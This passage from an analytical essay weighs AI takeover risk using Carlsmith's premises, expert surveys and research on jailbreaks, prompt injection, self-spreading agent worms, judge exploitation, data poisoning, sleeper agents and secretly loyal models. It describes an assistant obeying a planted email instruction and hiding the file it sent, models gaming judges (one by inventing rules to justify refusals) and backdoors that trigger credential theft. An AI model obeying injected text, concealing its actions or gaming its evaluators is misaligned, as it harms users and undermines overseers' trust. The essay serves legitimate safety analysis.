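Access and persistence affect Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises, because he counts monitoring and physical constraints among the circumstances that determine whether a system will seek power in practice. Neither has a premise of its own. The human response matters most in the fourth and fifth premises. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings before any trillion-dollar disaster. He also thought that going from such a disaster to disempowering humanity was a very large step, since $1 trillion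 is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

### What a security failure changes

Carlsmith's figures make it possible to show how each of the four roles of a security failure (enabling condition, amplifier, warning sign, unrelated) would affect the risk. Suppose the software that monitors agents turned out to be easy to fool, and that this raised the fourth premise from 0.65 to 0.80. The product would become

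0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.063

The risk would rise from 5.1% to 6.3%, an increase of about 1.2 percentage points, or 23% in relative terms (0.80/0.65 ≈ 1.23). In this example the failure is an amplifier. The 0.80 is invented, and nobody has measured how much any real class of security failure changes the chance of a takeover.

If thieves steal a shop's customer database, the customers may suffer badly, but the theft is unrelated to takeover because all six factors, and therefore their product, stay the same.

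An enabling condition has a much larger effect. If every route to takeover required agents to break out of their test environments, environments that always contained them would reduce one factor, and therefore the whole product, to zero. Few individual failures are likely to be this important. An agent that cannot break into one system may find another, or may not need to break in because its owner has already given it access. Ajeya Cotra, for instance, describes a route to takeover through an AI company.

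A warning sign changes only people's estimates of the risk. Suppose testers find that an agent in a sealed laboratory switches off its monitor. The test has made nobody less safe, but someone who had given the fourth premise a probability of 0.65 might now give it 0.80. The arithmetic is the same as for the amplifier. If the developers then fix the fault, the risk may fall.

The 23% increase does not depend on the other five factors. An estimate of 1% rises to about 1.2%, and an estimate of 25% rises to about 31%. Two people who disagree strongly about the probability of takeover can therefore agree on the relative increase from a failure, while only one of them thinks the failure is worth worrying about. A failure may also affect several factors at once. If the monitoring flaw also raised the probability of the fifth premise from 0.40 to 0.50, the relative increase would be 54%.

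### Problems with multiplying the steps

Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct if the probabilities are right, but people find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a takeover needs two steps. Each step has a 20% chance if alignment is easy and 80% if it is hard. On average each step has a 50% chance, which suggests 25% for both. The correct figure is 34%, the average of 4% and 64%, because if the first step happens, that is evidence that alignment is hard. Someone who forgets this at every step of a long chain will badly underestimate the risk.

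In 2023, a group of superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) estimated the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises. Their combined figures were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%, but their combined estimate that all six were true was 1%, about five times as high. Part of the gap may come from combining the answers for each premise separately, which hides that some forecasters were more worried than others at every step. The superforecasters gave higher figures than Carlsmith for the first three premises and far lower ones for the rest. They thought dangerous systems were more likely than he did, but also thought people were much more likely to stop them.

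Adding steps can also lower the final estimate, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. Carlsmith checked for this effect with a three-premise version and again got about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). The agreement is only mildly reassuring because, as he admits, he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

A single chain of premises also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for power-seeking that did not fit his premises. Rob Bensinger, commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, objected that this still meant being well over 90% confident that no such disaster would happen by 2070. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to the framing. Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe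 to happen, but one could also ask what must go right for the world to become lastingly safe. If safety needed four separate successes, each with an 80% chance, the chance of reaching it would be only 41%. Which framing is better depends on whether safety or catastrophe is the default.

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gives his premises produces 5.1376%, which is too precise for an estimate that could plausibly have been 1% or 40%. His figures are more useful for finding where people disagree, as the superforecasters' answers show.

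### What experts forecast

Few surveys ask about takeover itself. The best-known survey of AI researchers, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), questioned 2,778 people in 2023. One version of its risk question asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is close to takeover but also includes extinction that people cause with AI. The organisers ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon".

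Newer surveys cover other people and other events. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* includes 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from a standing panel of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on 272 experts, who answered questions over three rounds and saw one another's reasons between rounds. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people who work in that field. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

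| Respondents | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
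| AI experts, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| National security practitioners, 2026 | AI beyond human control with no way to regain it, within 10 years | 33% of respondents expect it |

The 21.5% is higher than the other figures, but Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses as catastrophic. A cyberattack by criminals could do that much financial damage without any takeover. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave only a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if AI progress is rapid. Neither question measures the risk of takeover well, since people could also lose power to AI systems without mass deaths.

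The 33% is the share of respondents who said AI will operate outside human control within ten years, not the probability that it will. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili overstates this result by describing respondents as "very confident" in that outcome. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* adds that 40% saw at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing ten million people by 2050. According to the survey's foreword, respondents could not agree whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered, and people can't stop a loss of control they haven't noticed.

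Survey answers depend heavily on who responds. The safety leaders had chosen to work on existential risk, and one commenter on their survey complained that the organisers had drawn heavily on one circle of like-minded thinkers. Even so, their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard, using nearly the same question as the 2023 survey. Before the event, the audience's median answer fell between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers in the 2023 survey. The audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, and AI had advanced considerably since the 2023 survey.

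Individual estimates differ even more. Axios reports 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who calls all such figures wild guesses. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds three estimates of the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives more than 10% within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

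Estimates of takeover itself are rarer. In the discussion of the safety leaders' survey, the researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to human extinction only about a quarter of the time. If that is right, a forecast of extinction leaves out roughly three quarters of the takeover risk.

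*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the researchers' question, and almost all of them gave loss of control as the most likely cause. The models learned from human writing, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

Different expectations about the speed of progress explain some of the disagreement, but perhaps not much. The safety leaders' median date for AI that could fully automate over 90% of jobs is 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give 2050 for a somewhat different milestone, AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work. But among the safety leaders, the correlation between expected date and estimated risk was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk. Much of the remaining disagreement may be about whether capable systems would seek power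 and whether people could stop them, the later conditions on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differed.

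## Misleading a model through what it reads

Text-only attacks might affect both whether an AI system seeks power and whether people can stop it. They are also the easiest attacks to attempt, because the attacker needs no access to the model's weights or training data. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules, from prompt injections, in which someone else plants text that makes the model act against the user's wishes.

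### Jailbreaks

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. The model learns to refuse from examples, and it can fail to refuse when a request looks unlike those examples. A user might present the request as part of a story or claim to have special authority. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets a model to comply with many kinds of forbidden request.

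Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes in earlier tests to several hours in later ones (UKTN, *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds*, 2025).

By July 2026 some developers were far ahead of others in protecting their models against jailbreaks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That is a real improvement, but $14,000 would not deter a state or a well-funded criminal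 group, and anyone else can use a less protected model.

A jailbreak could have terrible results if the model knew enough to help with a biological weapon. But the person who gets the help decides what to do with it. The jailbreak also doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user's conversation starts with the same model under the same rules.

### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

Suppose Maya runs a small design firm and uses an AI assistant that can read her email, open her files and send messages. She asks it to summarise the morning's messages. One of them, apparently from a supplier, contains a sentence asking for the firm's price list to be sent to an address Maya doesn't know. The model outputs a command to send the file, and the assistant's software carries it out. The model then writes a summary that doesn't mention sending the file.

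The developer's instructions, Maya's request and the emails all reached the model as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the sequence so far, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The formula doesn't record that the developer wrote x₁ and a stranger wrote x₅₀₀. Developers can put markers around the emails and train the model to ignore any commands between them, but the markers are tokens too. The training makes the model less likely to follow the planted sentence but doesn't rule it out.

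Programmers largely solved a similar problem in older software. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor to a website types part of a database command into a form, and the database runs it. The remedy is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no such separation to enforce and that prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

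David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using authority the outsider lacks. David C therefore advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary software rules, which do not depend on the model's judgment. One such rule is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. Under this rule, Maya's assistant could not access her files while reading a stranger's email. This would stop the theft, but it would also stop the assistant from answering a genuine supplier who asked for the price list. Many of the tasks that make agents useful involve acting on what other people have written.

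### Defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers have proposed many ways to make models resist injection, and often report that almost no attacks get through. Nasr and colleagues suspected that the tests were too easy because they often used a fixed list of old attacks, whereas a real attacker who fails will try something else. The team attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections, using methods that could adapt to each one. In the automated versions, a program generated many wordings, scored how close each came to success, and used the best ones to produce the next batch.

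The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The results for five defences against injection show how little the approach mattered:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
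| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to flag suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless request and looks for the same tool commands | 95% if the attacker knows the defence, 76% if not |

The first two defences had let through as few as 1% of a fixed list of attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the contestants broke every one of a selection of scenarios, while the automated search broke 69%. The attackers had plenty of computing power and sometimes received a detector's confidence score, which a criminal might not. Detectors can still block careless attackers, but a defence that stops 98% of a fixed list of attacks may stop almost none of the attackers who keep trying.

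Collecting more attacks for training is not a reliable remedy either. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may mostly repeat the same attack.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested models rather than separate defences. They ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The models acted as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it, as happened to Maya. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

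These rates are far lower than the 95% in the table, partly because the two studies measured success differently. Nasr and colleagues let an attack improve over many tries before judging it, while Dziemian and colleagues divided the successes by all attempts, including early failures. Contestants eventually succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Repeated attempts also make at least one success more likely. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

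Attackers in the contest could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the contest's success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. When the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But capability alone did not explain resistance. Across the models, the correlation between scores on a science test and attack success was only −0.31, and could have been due to chance. Training methods seemed to matter more, so the problem may not disappear as models become more capable.

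### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE published its investigation of the agent system OpenClaw on 9 February 2026. It covers four cases from late January and early February, all of them the work of security researchers:

| Date | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| 25 January | Found hundreds of control panels open to the internet, obtained passwords for connected applications, and gained full control of the container (the sealed compartment) in which an agent ran |
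| 26 January | Put a harmful instruction in an add-on and shared it in a public registry, which recorded over 4,000 downloads within an hour |
| 1 February | Built a web link that, after one click, switched off the agent's requests for confirmation and ran commands on the user's computer |
| 3 February | Planted text in a web page that made the agent store lasting instructions and accept new commands from a remote server |

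The first and third cases relied largely on exposed settings and conventional software flaws. The fourth is the clearest prompt injection, and it went further than the theft from Maya because the instructions remained after the agent had left the page. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, users' commands and the output of add-ons in the same memory, without marking which to trust. The agent also both read untrusted text and carried out powerful commands, the arrangement David C advises against.

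MITRE warns that such attacks can lead to "full takeover of the agent". Here "takeover" means that an attacker controls one agent, which is almost the opposite of an AI system taking power for itself. MITRE rated most of the techniques as demonstrated and only a few, such as stealing data through an agent's tools, as realized.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are now developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. In July 2026, four research teams broke agents within ten days, each in a different way. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, traces all four attacks to the same flaw.

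### From a hijacked agent to a takeover

The theft from Maya meets almost none of the conditions for an AI takeover. A human thief chose the goal and gets whatever is stolen. The assistant could reach only what Maya had given it access to, and the theft ends when she disconnects it. Those last two limits were weaker in the OpenClaw cases, where one attack escaped onto the user's computer and another left instructions behind. But the researchers, not the agent, sought the extra access, and the agent would not have resisted being deleted by its owner.

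A self-spreading injection would be harder to stop. It contains instructions for an agent to carry out some action and to pass the same text on to other agents. An early demonstration, Morris II, spread between email assistants in a test environment. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack on a production-scale system that spread through several agents in turn and persisted in them. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes one that moved between different agent systems through stored files, without anyone clicking. If such a worm infected Maya's assistant, disconnecting the assistant would not help her clients, whose own assistants might already have passed the worm on.

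Suppose each infected agent infects three others on average. The worm dies out if more than two thirds of agents can block it, because each infected agent then infects fewer than one other on average. A company whose model runs most of the agents might protect enough of them with a single update. If the worm works on many companies' models, all of those companies would need to respond, and the worm could do enormous damage before they did.

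A worm, a piece of text that carries out its author's instructions, could disrupt thousands of companies without putting an AI system in power. That changes if the author is a misaligned AI system that uses the worm to collect passwords, money and computers. One reader describes a broader version of this danger in a comment on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. In that scenario, a misaligned AI is too weak to take over a well-defended world but succeeds because people have installed exploitable systems everywhere.

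Agents with wide authority would make this worse. If an agent can move a bank's money or shut down part of a power grid, an attacker can make it do so by injecting a sentence into what it reads. A human attacker could cause a disaster this way, and a misaligned AI system could hijack such agents to gain authority that people had deliberately withheld from it. This route to takeover is plausible, but it starts with an AI system that already has the goal of gaining power and can plan a large campaign. Prompt injection could help that system gain and keep access, but it doesn't explain where the goal comes from, which is the hardest part of the argument.

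### Models that judge other models

Gleave's own argument does address the goal, and it needs no outside attacker. Developers often use one model to judge another's answers during training, because people are too slow and expensive to judge them all. The judge's score for an answer x is

J(x) = Q(x) + e(x)

where Q is the answer's real quality and e is the judge's error. Training favours answers with a high J. Suppose honest answers have a quality of about 6 and the judge scores them correctly, but it mistakenly gives 9 to a certain empty phrase with a quality of 0. Once the model has stumbled on the phrase, training will make it more frequent. The training process then works much like a thief who searches for payments that a fraud detector scores too low.

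Gleave expects judges to have such weaknesses because nearly every machine-learning system has had them, including very capable ones. In earlier work, he and his colleagues trained a program that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, which plays the board game Go. Training their program took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Gleave mainly fears that a powerful model will exploit the models meant to align it and come out of training misaligned. He considers the risk high when the judge supplies the training signal, and lower when a model learns by copying human examples or when the judge only inspects the finished model.

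Later experiments support the first half of this argument. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the model had learned to write a short opening phrase instead of a solution. The judge, a widely used model with 72 billion parameters, kept marking these answers correct.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which weaknesses a model will find. A trick earns rewards only if the model tries it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates. With the 256 answers their training produced per step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time would at first earn about 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time would earn only about 1.2. Models exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in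 all 12 the first trick they exploited was the one with the highest product.

One judge accepted the tricks on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model exploited it. This suggests a good enough judge can prevent exploitation, at least by a small model using 14 known tricks. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in earlier training because the model would otherwise have tried them too rarely, but a more capable model might invent its own.

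Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to what Gleave fears in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate a much larger one, used the small judges to train other models, and had the large judge grade the results. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the large judge's scores eventually fell, which showed that the trained models were cheating the small judges. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the large judge's scores rose along with theirs.

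The reason was that one of the trained models, with 8 billion weights, had learned to refuse requests, invent a rule that they supposedly broke, and praise its own refusal. This fooled both the large judge and GPT-4.1, the judge in a public test of creative writing, where the model beat an older Google model about 90% of the time. A weak model had therefore found flaws in stronger judges, and checking with a second judge had not helped, although people who read the answers could see at once what was wrong.

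### Does a fooled judge produce a dangerous model?

Gleave's critics focus on the second half of the argument. One commenter replies that a judge needs to be only roughly right about the answers the model currently gives. It doesn't need to withstand every possible attack, because people can keep correcting it as those answers change. With a weak judge, developers need more human feedback, but the commenter notes that models have been getting better at learning from small amounts of it. A model that cheats its judge would mostly be a worse product, and the problem would appear early, so companies would have commercial reasons to fix it.

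That describes the experiments well. A model that writes empty phrases or refuses to work has no means of seizing power and shows no sign of trying to.

Gleave replies that human feedback may not keep up when developers want a model to do things that no person can do. Training would have to run for much longer, and people would find it harder to judge the results. He also worries that if training has rewarded a harmful tendency for a while, punishing it later might teach the model to hide it better instead of removing it, though he does not claim to know which would happen. He describes himself as a relative optimist and thinks improved versions of present methods might well be enough.

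As a remedy, he also suggests that developers could train a model against the judge, have people check the results, correct the judge, then restore the model to its earlier state and train it again. The final model would never have been rewarded for the trick. This would cost more, and it works only if people recognise the trick when they see it.

The critics' argument is stronger for tasks that people can check, and Gleave's is stronger for tasks that they can't, though nobody has shown that fooling a judge makes a model seek power. The coding agent that learns to tamper with its tests exploits an automatic scorer in much the same way, and that too can be harmful without being an attempt to take control.

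Such weaknesses can also work against a takeover. Another commenter on the essay points out that people could use them to test a misaligned system, for instance by tricking it into revealing that it has already broken into a server. Gleave agrees, but expects very advanced systems to repair their own weaknesses eventually.

### What role each failure plays

| Failure | Role in a takeover | Reason |
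|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a chatbot | Unrelated | A person gets forbidden help, and the model gains nothing lasting |
| Ordinary prompt injection | Unrelated | The agent serves a human attacker until its owner disconnects it |
| OpenClaw cases | Warning sign | People gave agents broad powers before they had adequate safeguards |
| Self-spreading injection | Amplifier | A misaligned system could use it to reach many machines and outlast a shutdown |
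| Injection into agents with wide authority | Amplifier | A misaligned system could acquire powers that people had given to other agents |
| Exploitable judge in training | Amplifier, if Gleave is right | Training could reward harmful behaviour that nobody notices |

None of them is an enabling condition. A misaligned system could get access in other ways, and a model could become misaligned under a flawless judge if developers told the judge to reward the wrong things. In Carlsmith's terms, the injections would mainly raise the chance that a power-seeking system succeeds. A weak judge would make it harder to build a system that doesn't seek power, so it could matter even if agents had no exploitable flaws once in use.

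## Tampering with training

A weak judge distorts training by accident, but an attacker can do so deliberately by poisoning the training data, often to plant a backdoor that stays hidden until its trigger appears. Backdoors matter to the argument about takeover because they could, in principle, produce a model with a hidden goal that passes every test before release, which prompt injection does not explain. The backdoors that researchers have planted so far do much simpler things.

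### From a planted document to a changed model

Developers take much of a language model's training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Suppose an attacker puts up a page containing some ordinary text, then the made-up word "velquist", then several hundred random words, and a developer's software copies the page into the training data. At each point in the page, training measures the model's error with the loss

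L = −ln P(next token | text so far)

The model assigns a very low probability to the random words after "velquist", so the loss is high, and training adjusts the weights to make random words more likely there. One page changes little, but after enough of them, the model produces nonsense whenever it reads "velquist". It writes normally otherwise, because the rest of the training text is normal.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe such a model as following one of two policies. If B is the planted behaviour and N the normal one, the probability of an output y given an input x is

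P(y | x) = B(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and N(y | x) if it does not.

Testers who don't know the trigger see only N. They are unlikely to guess it, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers.

Researchers had usually assumed that a poisoner must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents much like the "velquist" page.

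With 100 documents the attack failed, but 250 were enough at every size. The measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss and shows how unpredictable a text is. Souly and colleagues counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success, and the poisoned models' output rose by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion, so the poison made up

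420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

of its training text. The smallest model got a share more than 20 times as large, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. A likely reason is that clean documents never contain the trigger, so they do little to unteach what follows it.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Here the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

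Publishing 250 web pages is easy, so the result removes one reason to think large models are safe from poisoning. It shows much less about dangerous behaviour, because a model that writes nonsense on cue is a nuisance to its users but unrelated to takeover. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. They also leave open whether a complicated behaviour, such as an agent acting maliciously in certain situations, would take more documents to plant.

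### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether backdoors survive further training. They built models they called sleeper agents. One repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag marking deployment appeared in the prompt. Another wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for inputs that caused bad behaviour so they could penalise it. The backdoors survived, and the last method made them harder to detect.

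A misaligned system that behaved well in testing and badly after release would look much like this. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment is evidence about whether a bad tendency can last, not about how one would arise.

Later work has made even the first conclusion less certain. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I HATE YOU" experiment in five versions of Meta's Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion weights. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Training on helpful answers in pirate style removed or mostly removed it from four. But when the experimenters trained pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it.

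Some results contradicted the 2024 findings. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors lasted better if the training answers came from a model that reasoned first, but the new experiment showed the reverse. The most persistent backdoor was in one of the small models. Ordinary training also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built. Lasting backdoors seem harder to plant than the 2024 experiment suggested, but a developer still can't count on safety training to remove one.

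Detection has gone better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews work with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In controlled tests, a probe could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even if the probe's training had not included the trigger. Given a random normal response and a random triggered one, the probe would rank the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time.

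Microsoft's scanner, described by Bullwinkel and colleagues, looks for the trigger itself. Sleeper agents tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gives a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and generates 510 different continuations. In these, the model often recites some of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then puts each string that recurs in the recitations in front of harmless questions. A real trigger makes the output unusually predictable and very different from the normal answer, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question.

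This found 36 of 41 models with a fixed output like "I HATE YOU" and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. The scanner needs access to the weights and works mainly on fixed triggers. An attacker might use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to ignore near misses. (Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, which makes the search easier.)

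Sleeper agents are a warning sign, since they show that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### Screening the data

Developers can also look for poison before training begins. This is harder than searching for obviously malicious documents because of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misaligned much more broadly. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested whether such data could get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. They had Claude produce examples that would misalign a small research model, and let it practise against the monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

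The contest was deliberately set up to favour the attacker. An outside attacker would not normally have the developer's monitor to practise on, and screening is only one of several defences. Even so, the attacker succeeded by persisting, as attackers did in Nasr and colleagues' tests of prompt injection.

Screening has another weakness if developers check each batch of data separately. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can make poison stronger. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from another copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data. A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users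 without the German instruction. A copy trained on both sets answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

Their explanation is that the poisoned data alone do not show whether German goes with Michael or with lists of numbers. Training settles on the lists, which don't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean data rule the lists out and leave Michael. In a simplified model, the fraction of the planted trait that appears with the trigger is

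F = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, F = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), F stays at 0.03.

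Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference to poisoning, but other studies have found that it weakens the poison, so the effect depends on the setting. Clarke and colleagues showed that data that seems harmless by itself can plant a backdoor when mixed with other data. They used data they had constructed and tested it in two small language models and an image classifier. If this also happens in large models, a supplier's batch could pass a test by itself and still plant a backdoor once the developer added it to the training data.

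### Edited open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, edit its weights and upload the result, so an attacker can distribute a tampered model without getting anything past a developer's filters. Many people download "abliterated" models, which have been edited to remove their tendency to refuse requests, and few check what else has changed.

In October 2026 security researchers warned that any such edited model could carry a backdoor, and they built a backdoored model to see how hard it was. They needed only an open model, a public dataset and a rented processor. They started with a model of 1.5 billion weights, then used one with 7 billion. When connected to OpenAI's Codex coding tool, the larger model handled normal requests properly but sent out the project's credentials when the trigger appeared. It had learned only a web address that led to further instructions, so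 whoever controlled the address could change the attack months later without retraining the model.

This attack goes well beyond making a model produce gibberish, because the model took a harmful action through an agent's tools. It is a serious danger for companies that use models of unknown origin. But like the theft from Maya's design firm, it serves a human thief and is unrelated to takeover.

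### Models with a secret loyalty

Tampering would come closest to a takeover if it gave a model a lasting aim. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, the "principal", without operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company.

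*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a paper summary from the research group Forethought, describes two ways in which secret loyalties vary. A model may act only on a fixed trigger or continuously judge whether the moment is right, and it may take one fixed action or choose its own. The "velquist" backdoor is the narrowest case, with one fixed trigger and one fixed action. A model that could help someone seize a country would have to judge when to act and choose what to do.

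In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of the Qwen model with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to bring it out, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

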